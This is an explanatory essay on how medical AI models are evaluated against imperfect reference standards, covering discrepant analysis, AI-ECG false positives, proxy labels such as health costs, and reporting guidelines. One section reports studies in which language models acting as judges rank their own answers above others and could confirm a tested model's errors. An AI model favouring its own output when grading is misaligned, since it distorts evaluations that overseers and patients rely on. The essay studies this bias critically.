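*Prospective validation protocol for artificial intelligence-assisted standardization of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised scores* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a model that adjusts a patient's CRS-R score for problems such as sedation or paralysis. Two examiners will each assess the patient. The model will combine one examiner's scores with an EEG and clinical information, and three experts who have not seen its output will set the reference score.

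However, the experts' reference will be based on the same two bedside assessments that the model uses as inputs. The experts will also record the best credible response from either assessment, so the reference will tend to be higher than a single examiner's score. A model might therefore reduce its average error simply by raising most scores slightly. If the EEG correctly indicates consciousness in a patient who shows no sign of it, the model's higher score will count as an error, because the experts will judge only behaviour.

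### Can tests of consciousness validate each other?

Bayne and colleagues discuss three ways to validate a test of consciousness. One is to argue that it is a version of a test people already accept. If doctors accept squeezing a hand on request as evidence of consciousness, they should also accept imagining tennis on request in a scanner. This is a good argument for command-following in a scanner, but it assumes the accepted test is valid and doesn't apply to patients who cannot understand the request.

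Another approach is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. The complexity index, for example, was inspired by integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how a system combines information. But researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and supporting any of them requires evidence about who is conscious, which the test is supposed to provide. Negro and Mudrik reply in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that the complexity index no longer depends much on its theory because it has worked so well in practice, notably at predicting recovery. That success supports using the index for prognosis, but it is weaker evidence that the index detects consciousness.

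Bayne and colleagues favour what they call the *iterative natural kind* strategy. A natural kind is a category that exists in nature whether or not people find it useful, such as a chemical element. If consciousness is a natural kind, different tests for it should tend to agree because they detect the same underlying thing. The strategy has four steps:

1. Try many tests on people who can report their experience, and give more weight to those that agree with the reports and each other.
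2. Apply these tests to a similar group, such as patients with brain injuries, and add new tests that suit that group.
3. See which tests still agree, and revise the weight given to each one, including for the first group.
4. Move on to less similar groups, such as other animals.

They compare this with the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched feelings of hot and cold. Once different thermometers agreed and helped explain other observations, people used them to correct those feelings. Similarly, a set of brain tests might one day justify overruling a bedside diagnosis.

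Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept the strategy but object to leaving animals until late. Researchers already have many tests for animals, including tests of learning, planning and how an animal weighs pain against reward. Applying them to many species at different ages would give researchers far more data on which tests agree. Brown and colleagues also ask whether the complexity index tracks experience itself or functional states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which might occur with or without experience.

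Critics of latent class models also raise this second point. Several tests may agree because they all detect wakefulness, or because a milder injury improves every result. Bayne and colleagues recommend tests that are unlikely to share errors, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. The comparison with thermometers is also optimistic at present, because functional MRI and EEG agreed barely more often than expected by chance about which patients followed commands.

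Negro and Mudrik propose using the results as weighted evidence that makes consciousness more or less probable, since no test can be conclusive. This suits decisions about patients, but the weights depend on error rates that are hard to estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient has a 20% chance of being conscious, and the patient's complexity index is then above the cut-off. With a sensitivity of 92%, the probability rises to 70% if the false positive rate is 10%, but only to 43% if it is 30%. The best direct evidence about the false positive rate comes from sleeping and anaesthetised volunteers, but the rate may be different in patients with severe brain injuries.

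## When a model contradicts its reference, which should be believed?

Evaluators normally count every disagreement between a model and its reference as the model's mistake, which is reasonable when the reference is much more accurate than the model. But suppose a reference answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases, a model does so in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. The two disagree in 14% of cases, and the model is right in 68% of those. Counting every disagreement against the model puts its accuracy at 86% instead of 95%.

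If the model were right in only 80% of cases, it would be right in 31% of the disagreements. Evaluators therefore need to know how accurate the model is to decide whether to believe it or the reference, but that accuracy is what they were trying to measure.

### Checking only the disagreements

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that researchers should generally avoid retesting only the disputed cases, because the resulting accuracy estimates are biased. Laboratories that evaluate tests for infections call this method *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference, use a further test on the samples where the two disagree, and recalculate the new test's accuracy with the corrected labels.

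The bias is easiest to see when the further test is useless. In this invented example with 1,000 patients, a coin toss settles each disagreement between the model and the reference.

| | Before | After the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive, label positive | 80 | 100 |
| Model positive, label negative | 40 | 20 |
| Model negative, label positive | 20 | 10 |
| Model negative, label negative | 860 | 870 |
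| Sensitivity | 80% | 91% |
| Specificity | 96% | 98% |

Both scores rise although the coin tosses contain no information. Each toss either leaves a disputed label alone or changes it to match the model. Nobody re-checks the cases where the model and the reference agree, so those cases still count as correct and the model's score cannot fall.

Checking only the disagreements would leave some bias even if the further test were perfect. Suppose the model and the reference are each right in 85% of cases, and both give the same wrong answer in 10%. They disagree in another 10%, and the model is wrong in half of those. After the check, the model appears to be right in 95% of cases, because the errors it shares with the reference still count as correct. A model that copies the reference has no disagreements to check, so it appears to be right in every case.

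*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* shows how much retesting disputed samples can change the results of a small study. For one of the two bacteria it covered, the new test had a sensitivity of 91% (10 of 11) and a specificity of 96% (45 of 47). After the researchers retested the three disputed samples, both figures rose to 100%. The number of samples positive on the new test also rose from 12 to 14, and correcting the reference labels could not have caused that increase.

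Some laboratories still use the method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested only the samples on which two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed, then took the majority of the three results as the reference. The new test's own result therefore helped determine the reference it was judged against, as the AI's did in the veterinary study. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled disagreements better, by investigating them and reporting the findings without using them to recalculate the test's accuracy.

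### Checking some of the agreements too

Evaluators can avoid the bias of checking only disagreements by also checking a random sample of cases where the model and the reference agree. For example, if the two agree on 9,000 of 10,000 scans, a panel with better evidence could review 900 scans in total, some from the agreements and some from the disagreements.

| | Scans | Reviewed | Model right | Reference right |
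|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reference agree | 9,000 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 570 (95%) |
| Model and reference disagree | 1,000 | 300 | 180 (60%) | 120 (40%) |

The model's estimated accuracy is (0.95 × 9,000 + 0.60 × 1,000) / 10,000, or 91.5%. The same calculation gives 89.5% for the reference. Discrepant analysis would have given 96% for the model, because it counts all 9,000 agreements as correct.

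This is a form of two-phase verification. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether such designs remove enough of the bias. With random samples weighted as above, only the panel's own mistakes should remain.

Checking only the disagreements can still show whether the model or the reference is right more often. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so agreements don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example, the model is right on 200 more scans than the reference (20% of the 1,000 on which they disagree), which puts it 2 percentage points ahead overall.

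The reviewers should not know the model's answer, the reference answer, or whether the two agreed. A reviewer who knows a case is disputed may search harder for a subtle abnormality, and one who knows which answer came from the AI may defer to it or resist it. Including cases where the model and the reference agreed helps hide which ones are disputed. The reviewers also need better evidence than the original readers had, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

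### Electrocardiograms and weak hearts

Later events sometimes show that a disagreement was informative. The best-known case involves the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick and cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors usually use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, to measure how well the heart pumps. The scan gives the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

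Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, used paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to train a neural network to recognise weak pumping, defined as an ejection fraction of 35% or less, from the ECG alone. In another 52,870 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. It flagged about one in seven of the patients whose echocardiograms showed an ejection fraction above 35%.

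Among patients without weak pumping, those the network had apparently flagged by mistake later developed it at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). One of the researchers, Paul Friedman, said in a Mayo Clinic news release that the network was "presumably" detecting subtle changes that appear before the heart muscle weakens.

Even if Friedman is right, the echocardiograms were not necessarily wrong. If the network is meant to detect whether a patient's heart pumps weakly today, these patients were false positives. If it is meant to detect heart muscle disease, it may have been right about some of them, and the echocardiogram was too narrow a reference.

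One less impressive explanation is that some of the flagged hearts were already somewhat weak. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of the network's false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. The review also reports that raising the cut-off to 50% increased the positive predictive value from 35% to 63.4%, which implies a share closer to 44%. Either way, many of the predictions counted as errors only because of where the researchers set the cut-off.

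Another explanation is that the network detects risk factors for weak pumping. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people with normal hearts are elderly, and that 30% of these 200 will develop weak pumping, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. A network that detects only signs of age flags 120 of the elderly people and 40 of the others, at random within each group. Of the 160 flagged people, 37 (23%) develop weak pumping, compared with 43 of the other 840 (5%). The flagged people have more than four times the risk, although the network has detected nothing about their heart muscle.

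Researchers can test this explanation by adjusting for known risk factors. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* followed 1,007 patients for two years. Patients with a positive result had 3.37 times the rate of major cardiac events of those with a negative result, and 1.93 times the rate after adjustment, so risk factors explained much, but not all, of the association. The comparison included patients whose hearts were already weak, so it does not show how much risk factors contribute among false positives.

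Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, tested a Korean model on patients with left bundle branch block, an electrical fault that makes ECGs harder to interpret. They examined the model's false positives. Weak pumping (an ejection fraction of 40% or less) later appeared in 38% of the false positives and 8.5% of the true negatives. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, patients with a positive result still developed weak pumping at 5.16 times the rate of those with a negative result (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 7.86).

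This is evidence against the simplest version of the risk-factor explanation, but Lee and colleagues did not adjust for the ejection fraction at the start. A quarter of the false positives began at 47% or lower, not far above the cut-off. The median follow-up was only 117 days, and many of the hearts that declined so quickly could easily have been borderline already. Lee and colleagues could also detect a decline only in patients who had another echocardiogram, which doctors are more likely to order when they are worried.

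Electrical problems in the heart can also cause false positives in these models. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, 49% of the false positives had abnormally slow electrical activation of the heart's main chambers, compared with 13% of the true negatives. About a quarter of the false positives had an ejection fraction just above the cut-off.

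Most of the people these models flag are false positives, so it matters how those results are interpreted. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, which covered 13,960 American patients, only 30.5% of those with a positive result had a low ejection fraction. In *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the Korean model to 60,711 health checks. It flagged 377, of which only 29 (7.7%) showed weak pumping.

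Reviews differ in how strongly they state the evidence on future risk. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) says that such models can identify people at higher risk even when their echocardiogram is normal. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes a European test of the same idea as only a "moderate success".

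Outcomes can also favour the reference. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* is about heart failure in which the ejection fraction is normal. The researchers followed patients for a median of four years and counted deaths from heart disease and hospital admissions for heart failure.

| Model | Reference | Patients who died or were admitted |
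|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 5.3% |
| Negative | Positive | 2.5% |
| Positive | Negative | 0.5% |
| Negative | Negative | 0.2% |

The false positives did slightly worse than the true negatives, as in the study by Attia and colleagues. But patients labelled positive only by the reference did much worse than those labelled positive only by the model, so the reference was the better guide to these outcomes.

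### Trials that need no answer for each patient

A randomised trial avoids having to decide whether the model or the reference was right about each patient. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the model, then count outcomes such as deaths. If patients do better with the model, it has helped them, even if its predictions contradicted the reference in individual cases.

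This works only if the outcome matters in itself. A trial that counts diagnoses, such as the cancers found at screening in the Swedish mammography trial, still depends on a reference standard. So would a trial that counted how many people with a low ejection fraction the ECG network found.

Trials of patient outcomes often have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital admissions from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need nearly 150,000 people. Researchers can reduce this number by randomising only the patients about whom the model and the doctor disagree, since the others would receive the same care in both groups. If the two disagree about one patient in ten, including everybody makes the average effect a tenth as large, and the trial needs about a hundred times as many participants. However, randomising the patients they disagree about is ethical only if nobody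 has good grounds for preferring the doctor's decision.

A trial also tests the model together with how doctors respond to it. If patients do no better, the model may have been wrong, doctors may have ignored it, or the treatment may not work. Even a clearly positive result would not show which of the model's disputed answers were right. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the result is available.

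### Answers that cannot all be right

Evaluators can sometimes find errors without a reference, because some predictions contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of an ejection fraction below 35% and a 20% chance of one below 50%. At least one of these figures is wrong, because everyone below 35% is also below 50%.

A model should also give the same answer for two ECGs recorded a minute apart, unless the heart has changed in between. If its yes-or-no answers differ for 8% of such pairs, its average error rate is at least 4%, because one answer in each differing pair must be wrong, just as one of two dentists who disagree about a tooth must be wrong.

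These *consistency checks* take little effort, and evaluators can use them on cases that are too hard for experts. They can also help when a model disagrees with its reference on a particular case. For example, if the model reverses its answer on a second recording, evaluators have little reason to trust its first answer over the echocardiogram.

But passing the checks is only weak evidence of accuracy. A model that calls every heart healthy is consistent, and so is one that always mistakes the effect of a pacemaker for weak muscle. Failing a check does not show which of the model's answers was wrong.

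### Models as adjudicators

Expert reviewers are expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to judge which answer is right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this practice, found that models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Whether 83% is good depends on how often experts agree with each other on the same task.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They asked language models to grade answers to clinical cases using the same scoring instructions as physicians. The table shows results for the best of three leading commercial models on each task.

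| Task | Best model | Its agreement with physicians | Physicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Real emergency cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles (NEJM) | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

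The table makes the models look better than they would in practice, because an evaluator would have to choose a model before knowing which was best. On the "Landmark" cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time.

Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with them rose from 82% to 92% on the published puzzles, and from 46% to 61% on the "Landmark" cases. This makes grading cheaper but doesn't show whether the physicians were right. The researchers suggest that the model may have given one generous grade because it had learned from a lenient physician's scores.

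Adding more models to the jury may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes work by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five models matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and juries improved agreement only slightly. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a jury of models matched the original expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel re-scored only 30 cases.

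In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), pooling four models did not improve on the best single model, and the result depended heavily on the voting rule. Agreement with the stricter of two clinicians had a kappa of 0.30 when an answer needed two votes to pass and 0.56 when it needed all four. The two clinicians agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.47, so it is not clear what the models should have matched.

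A model may also favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from American physicians and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models which one wrote each answer reduced the preference slightly, so it probably comes from the style or content of the answers. The physicians' review was incomplete, so the study cannot show whether each model or the other seven ranked its answer correctly.

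Other evidence is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three commercial models they tested. They used scores instead of rankings, which may partly explain the difference, because Ansari and colleagues also got inconsistent results from scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did but still ranked them higher. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the apparent bias arises because models are unsure which answer is right. Allowing for this uncertainty removed almost all of the bias on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant self-preference on a multiple-choice general knowledge test.

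More capable models do not seem to be fairer judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce models' bias toward their own output and sometimes made it worse. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

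The cause of a model's self-preference hardly matters when settling disputes. An adjudicating model will confirm the tested model's mistakes whether it makes the same errors or favors the same style. In the earlier example, the panel sided with the reference on 120 of the 300 disputed scans. If an adjudicating model wrongly favored the tested model on half of those 120 and judged the rest correctly, the tested model would appear to be right in 80% of disputes instead of 60%. Its apparent lead over the reference would grow from 2 percentage points to 6.

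Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing an adjudicator from a different developer and hiding which answer came from the model. They should also have experts judge a random sample of the same cases, including some disagreements, without seeing the adjudicator's decisions. Prediction-powered inference can then use the experts' labels to correct the adjudicator's average error. This is safer than assuming an adjudicator that did well on one medical task will do well on another.

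## How should a proxy be chosen and reported?

Evaluators can avoid many mismatches between a model and its reference by choosing a suitable reference before testing the model. The choice matters even more when developers also train the model on that reference, because the model then learns to predict whatever the reference measures. In two American studies, changing the reference changed which patients appeared to need help.

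### Health costs as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

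The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average, probably because they faced more barriers to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore ranked them below White patients who were no sicker.

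Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used for training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
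| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An evaluator who scored these models on cost would have ranked the first one highest. Scoring them on chronic conditions reverses the order.

A separate simulation produced a larger change by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the 46.5% describes an ideal selection, not the output of a trained model.

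The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because people who see doctors less often are diagnosed with fewer conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked blood tests and blood pressure as well. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, which supports the original finding. None of these measures shows who would benefit most from the programme, although health systems assume that the sickest patients would.

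The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label from cost to an index of cost and health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, want developers to also model the causes of such gaps, including how access to care affects costs. This would make the assumptions behind a proxy explicit, but data alone usually cannot show which causal model is right.

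Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied what developers can do when they have only the flawed label. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it also shifts selection towards people who already receive a lot of care. Because the data were synthetic copies of the original records, this result supports the explanation but does not replicate the finding in new patients.

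*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity. That is plausible if the test uses only averages, since sicker patients do cost more overall. Comparing cost with health separately in each group would have revealed the gap.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues investigated why Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Radiologists judge severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Pierson's team instead trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites the study as an example of machine learning designed to reduce a health disparity.

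The team trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295.

| Adjustment | Racial gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

A network trained to predict pain has an advantage over a grade that was not designed to do so. It might also have recognised patients' race from the X-rays and learned that Black patients report more pain. The network still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it must have learned something else too, but this result does not show how much of the 43% came from recognising race.

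In a more convincing experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse groups of the same size. The network trained without Black patients could not have learned directly that Black patients report more pain, so at least part of the gap probably reflects damage that is visible on X-rays but missing from the grade.

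Researchers led by Dartmouth Health later used the same collection of X-rays to train networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63 respectively, although a knee X-ray cannot show what someone eats or drinks. Their predictions probably relied on differences between clinics, scanners or groups of patients. Pierson's team had checked for some of these shortcuts and found no sign of them, but only a test on X-rays from elsewhere could largely settle whether their model relied on any.

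The choice of label could affect treatment. If surgeons judged severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether surgery would help these additional patients. A patient's own report is the right reference for a claim about pain, but showing who should have surgery requires evidence of what happens after it.

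### Choosing a proxy

Evaluators can choose a proxy in six steps:

1. **State the claim.** It should name the patients, the condition and the time period.
2. **List the possible references**, including any that are too expensive to use on everyone.
3. **Rate each one** on independence, accuracy, construct validity, completeness (how many patients have a result) and error by group (whether it is wrong more often for some patients than others).
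4. **Name one as primary.** Rule out any that measure the wrong thing, even if they do well on everything else.
5. **Plan a sensitivity analysis** with a second reference whose errors have different causes, and decide what to conclude if the two disagree.
6. **Register the plan** before scoring the model. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend registration partly because it prevents selective reporting. Without it, an evaluator could try two references and present the more flattering one as primary.

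Anyone who rates a proxy should explain the rating. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The developers of the cost algorithm could have answered yes in good faith.

Checking for error by group does not always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels, and reports that it identified the least biased label in the cost example using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

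### An example: dementia risk from retinal photographs

Suppose a developer claims that a model can predict from a retinal photograph which people over 65 will develop dementia within five years. The evaluators consider four reference standards.

| Reference | Independence | Accuracy | Construct validity | Completeness | Error by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory clinic assessment of everyone after five years | Good | Good | Good | Fair: some people die or drop out | Fair: tests may suit some languages and levels of education better |
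| Dementia diagnosis in health records | Good | Fair: misses undiagnosed cases | Good | Good | Poor: some groups see doctors less |
| Blood p-tau217 on the day of the photograph | Good | Poor: many people with high levels stay well for years | Poor: measures Alzheimer's pathology | Good | Fair: kidney disease raises it |
| Eye specialists' opinion of the photograph | Poor: same image | Unknown | Poor: measures visible changes in the eye | Good | Unknown |

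The clinic assessment is the best primary reference, and health records are a useful second one because they cover people who miss the assessment. The independence ratings apply only if nobody tells the patients' doctors what the model predicted. If the developer claimed instead that the model detects current Alzheimer's pathology, the blood test would be a much better reference and the clinic assessment would be a worse one.

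Suppose 2,000 people have photographs and 1,600 of them attend the assessment. Of those who attend, 160 have dementia, and the model had flagged 104 of them, a sensitivity of 65%. Health records show dementia in 60 of the 400 people who do not attend, and the model had flagged 30 of them. The sensitivity across all 2,000 people is then 134/220, or 61%.

The records probably miss some cases. If they contain only two-thirds of the cases among people who did not attend, they miss 30, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 66%, depending on how many of those 30 the model flagged. A screening service that required at least 60% would accept the model on the primary result alone, but the true sensitivity could be below that.

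The evaluators should also compare the model with a simple prediction based on age, in case the network has mainly learned to estimate age from the retina.

### What the guidelines require

The main guidelines for medical AI cover different kinds of study. Three list what authors should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge the risk of bias.

| Guideline | Used for |
|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition |
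| CLAIM 2024 | Studies of AI in medical imaging |
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test a prediction model |
| PROBAST+AI | Appraising the participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis of a prediction study |

STARD-AI is the newest of the three reporting guidelines. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, after consulting more than 240 people. It adds or changes 18 items compared with STARD 2015, including some on datasets and fairness. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also requires authors to discuss their study's limitations, "including sources of potential bias, statistical uncertainty, and generalisability".

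In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recommend combining guidelines when a study fits more than one. The retinal study would need TRIPOD+AI because it tests a prediction, and CLAIM because its input is an image. They also say that reporting annotation methods, raters' expertise and agreement is "essential to properly interpret AI performance".

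Alkhattab and Bokhary write that the reporting guidelines STARD-AI, CLAIM 2024 and TRIPOD+AI all require authors to describe the reference method and why they chose it, how many people labelled the cases and their qualifications, and how much the labels varied. But none requires authors to say whether the label was "ascertained independently of the index test" (the test being evaluated). A study could therefore follow every item and hide the model's results from the people who set the reference, yet still test the model against readings of the same X-rays it was given.

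The original PROBAST, a 2019 tool for appraising prediction model studies, included a question about whether researchers had determined the outcome without knowledge of the predictors. For a model that reads X-rays, the predictor is the X-ray, so a label based on the same X-ray fails that test.

More specialised guidelines add detail. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* requires authors to justify the reference standard and acknowledge its known limitations, although it accepts feasibility as a justification. In *RIDGE*, a checklist for models that outline structures on medical images, Maleki, Moy and colleagues (2024) ask authors to explain how the choice of reference might affect their conclusions.

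In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA tells developers without a proper reference standard to report positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. It also advises against discrepant analysis.

### Do authors comply?

Compliance varies between fields. For *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* (Getzmann, Nulle and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists rated 25 studies with a ten-item checklist. One item requires authors to define the reference and describe the labelling, including how far observers varied. On average, the raters judged that 74.6% of the studies met it. Reporting was much better than in dental AI, where most audited studies gave no agreement statistic for their labels. But only 5.2% of the rib studies fully described their design, mostly because the others did not explain how they chose their sample size.

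*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of models that read breast cancer pathology reports. Using PROBAST+AI, it rated five of the nine as low risk in every area. Ratings varied most for the outcome area, which covers the reference standard. Its summary table gives an agreement figure for six studies, marks it as not reported for two, and lists only adjudication by a pathologist for the ninth.

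One of the six shows why an agreement figure is not enough. According to the table, its reference combined the answers of GPT-4o and a human annotator, and a physician settled their disagreements. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. It scored 96.1%, slightly above the human annotator's 95.4%, while the smallest competing model scored 75.0%. Any mistake that GPT-4o shared with the annotator would have counted as correct. This incorporation bias may be small, but it favours GPT-4o over every other model tested.

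### Do strict standards favour rich hospitals?

A large teaching hospital can pay for better references, such as PET scans, several specialist readers and years of follow-up, but a small rural hospital cannot. If journals and regulators accepted only studies with such references, most evidence would come from well-equipped hospitals, whose patients may differ from those elsewhere. Useful tools would also reach patients later, and the delay would matter most where patients have no specialist to consult.

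This is a good argument against requiring the best reference in every study, but not against requiring authors to describe the one they used. Stating that a single radiologist labelled the images takes no extra work. Measuring agreement takes more, but evaluators can do it on the test set alone. Maleki and colleagues generally expect at least three experts to label the images for testing, but accept one set of labels per patient for training. At two minutes per image, three readers would need 50 hours in total to label 500 images. A hospital that cannot spare that much time could have a second reader label a random sample of 100 images in a little over three hours.

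Hospitals can also save money by using an expensive reference on only some patients, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest. Several hospitals could share a well-labelled test set if each added some of its own patients to check that the results still held.

If even that is impossible, the developer can claim only that the tool agrees with radiologists. Overstating its accuracy would be more dangerous at a rural hospital than at a teaching hospital, because the rural hospital has fewer ways to catch the tool's mistakes.
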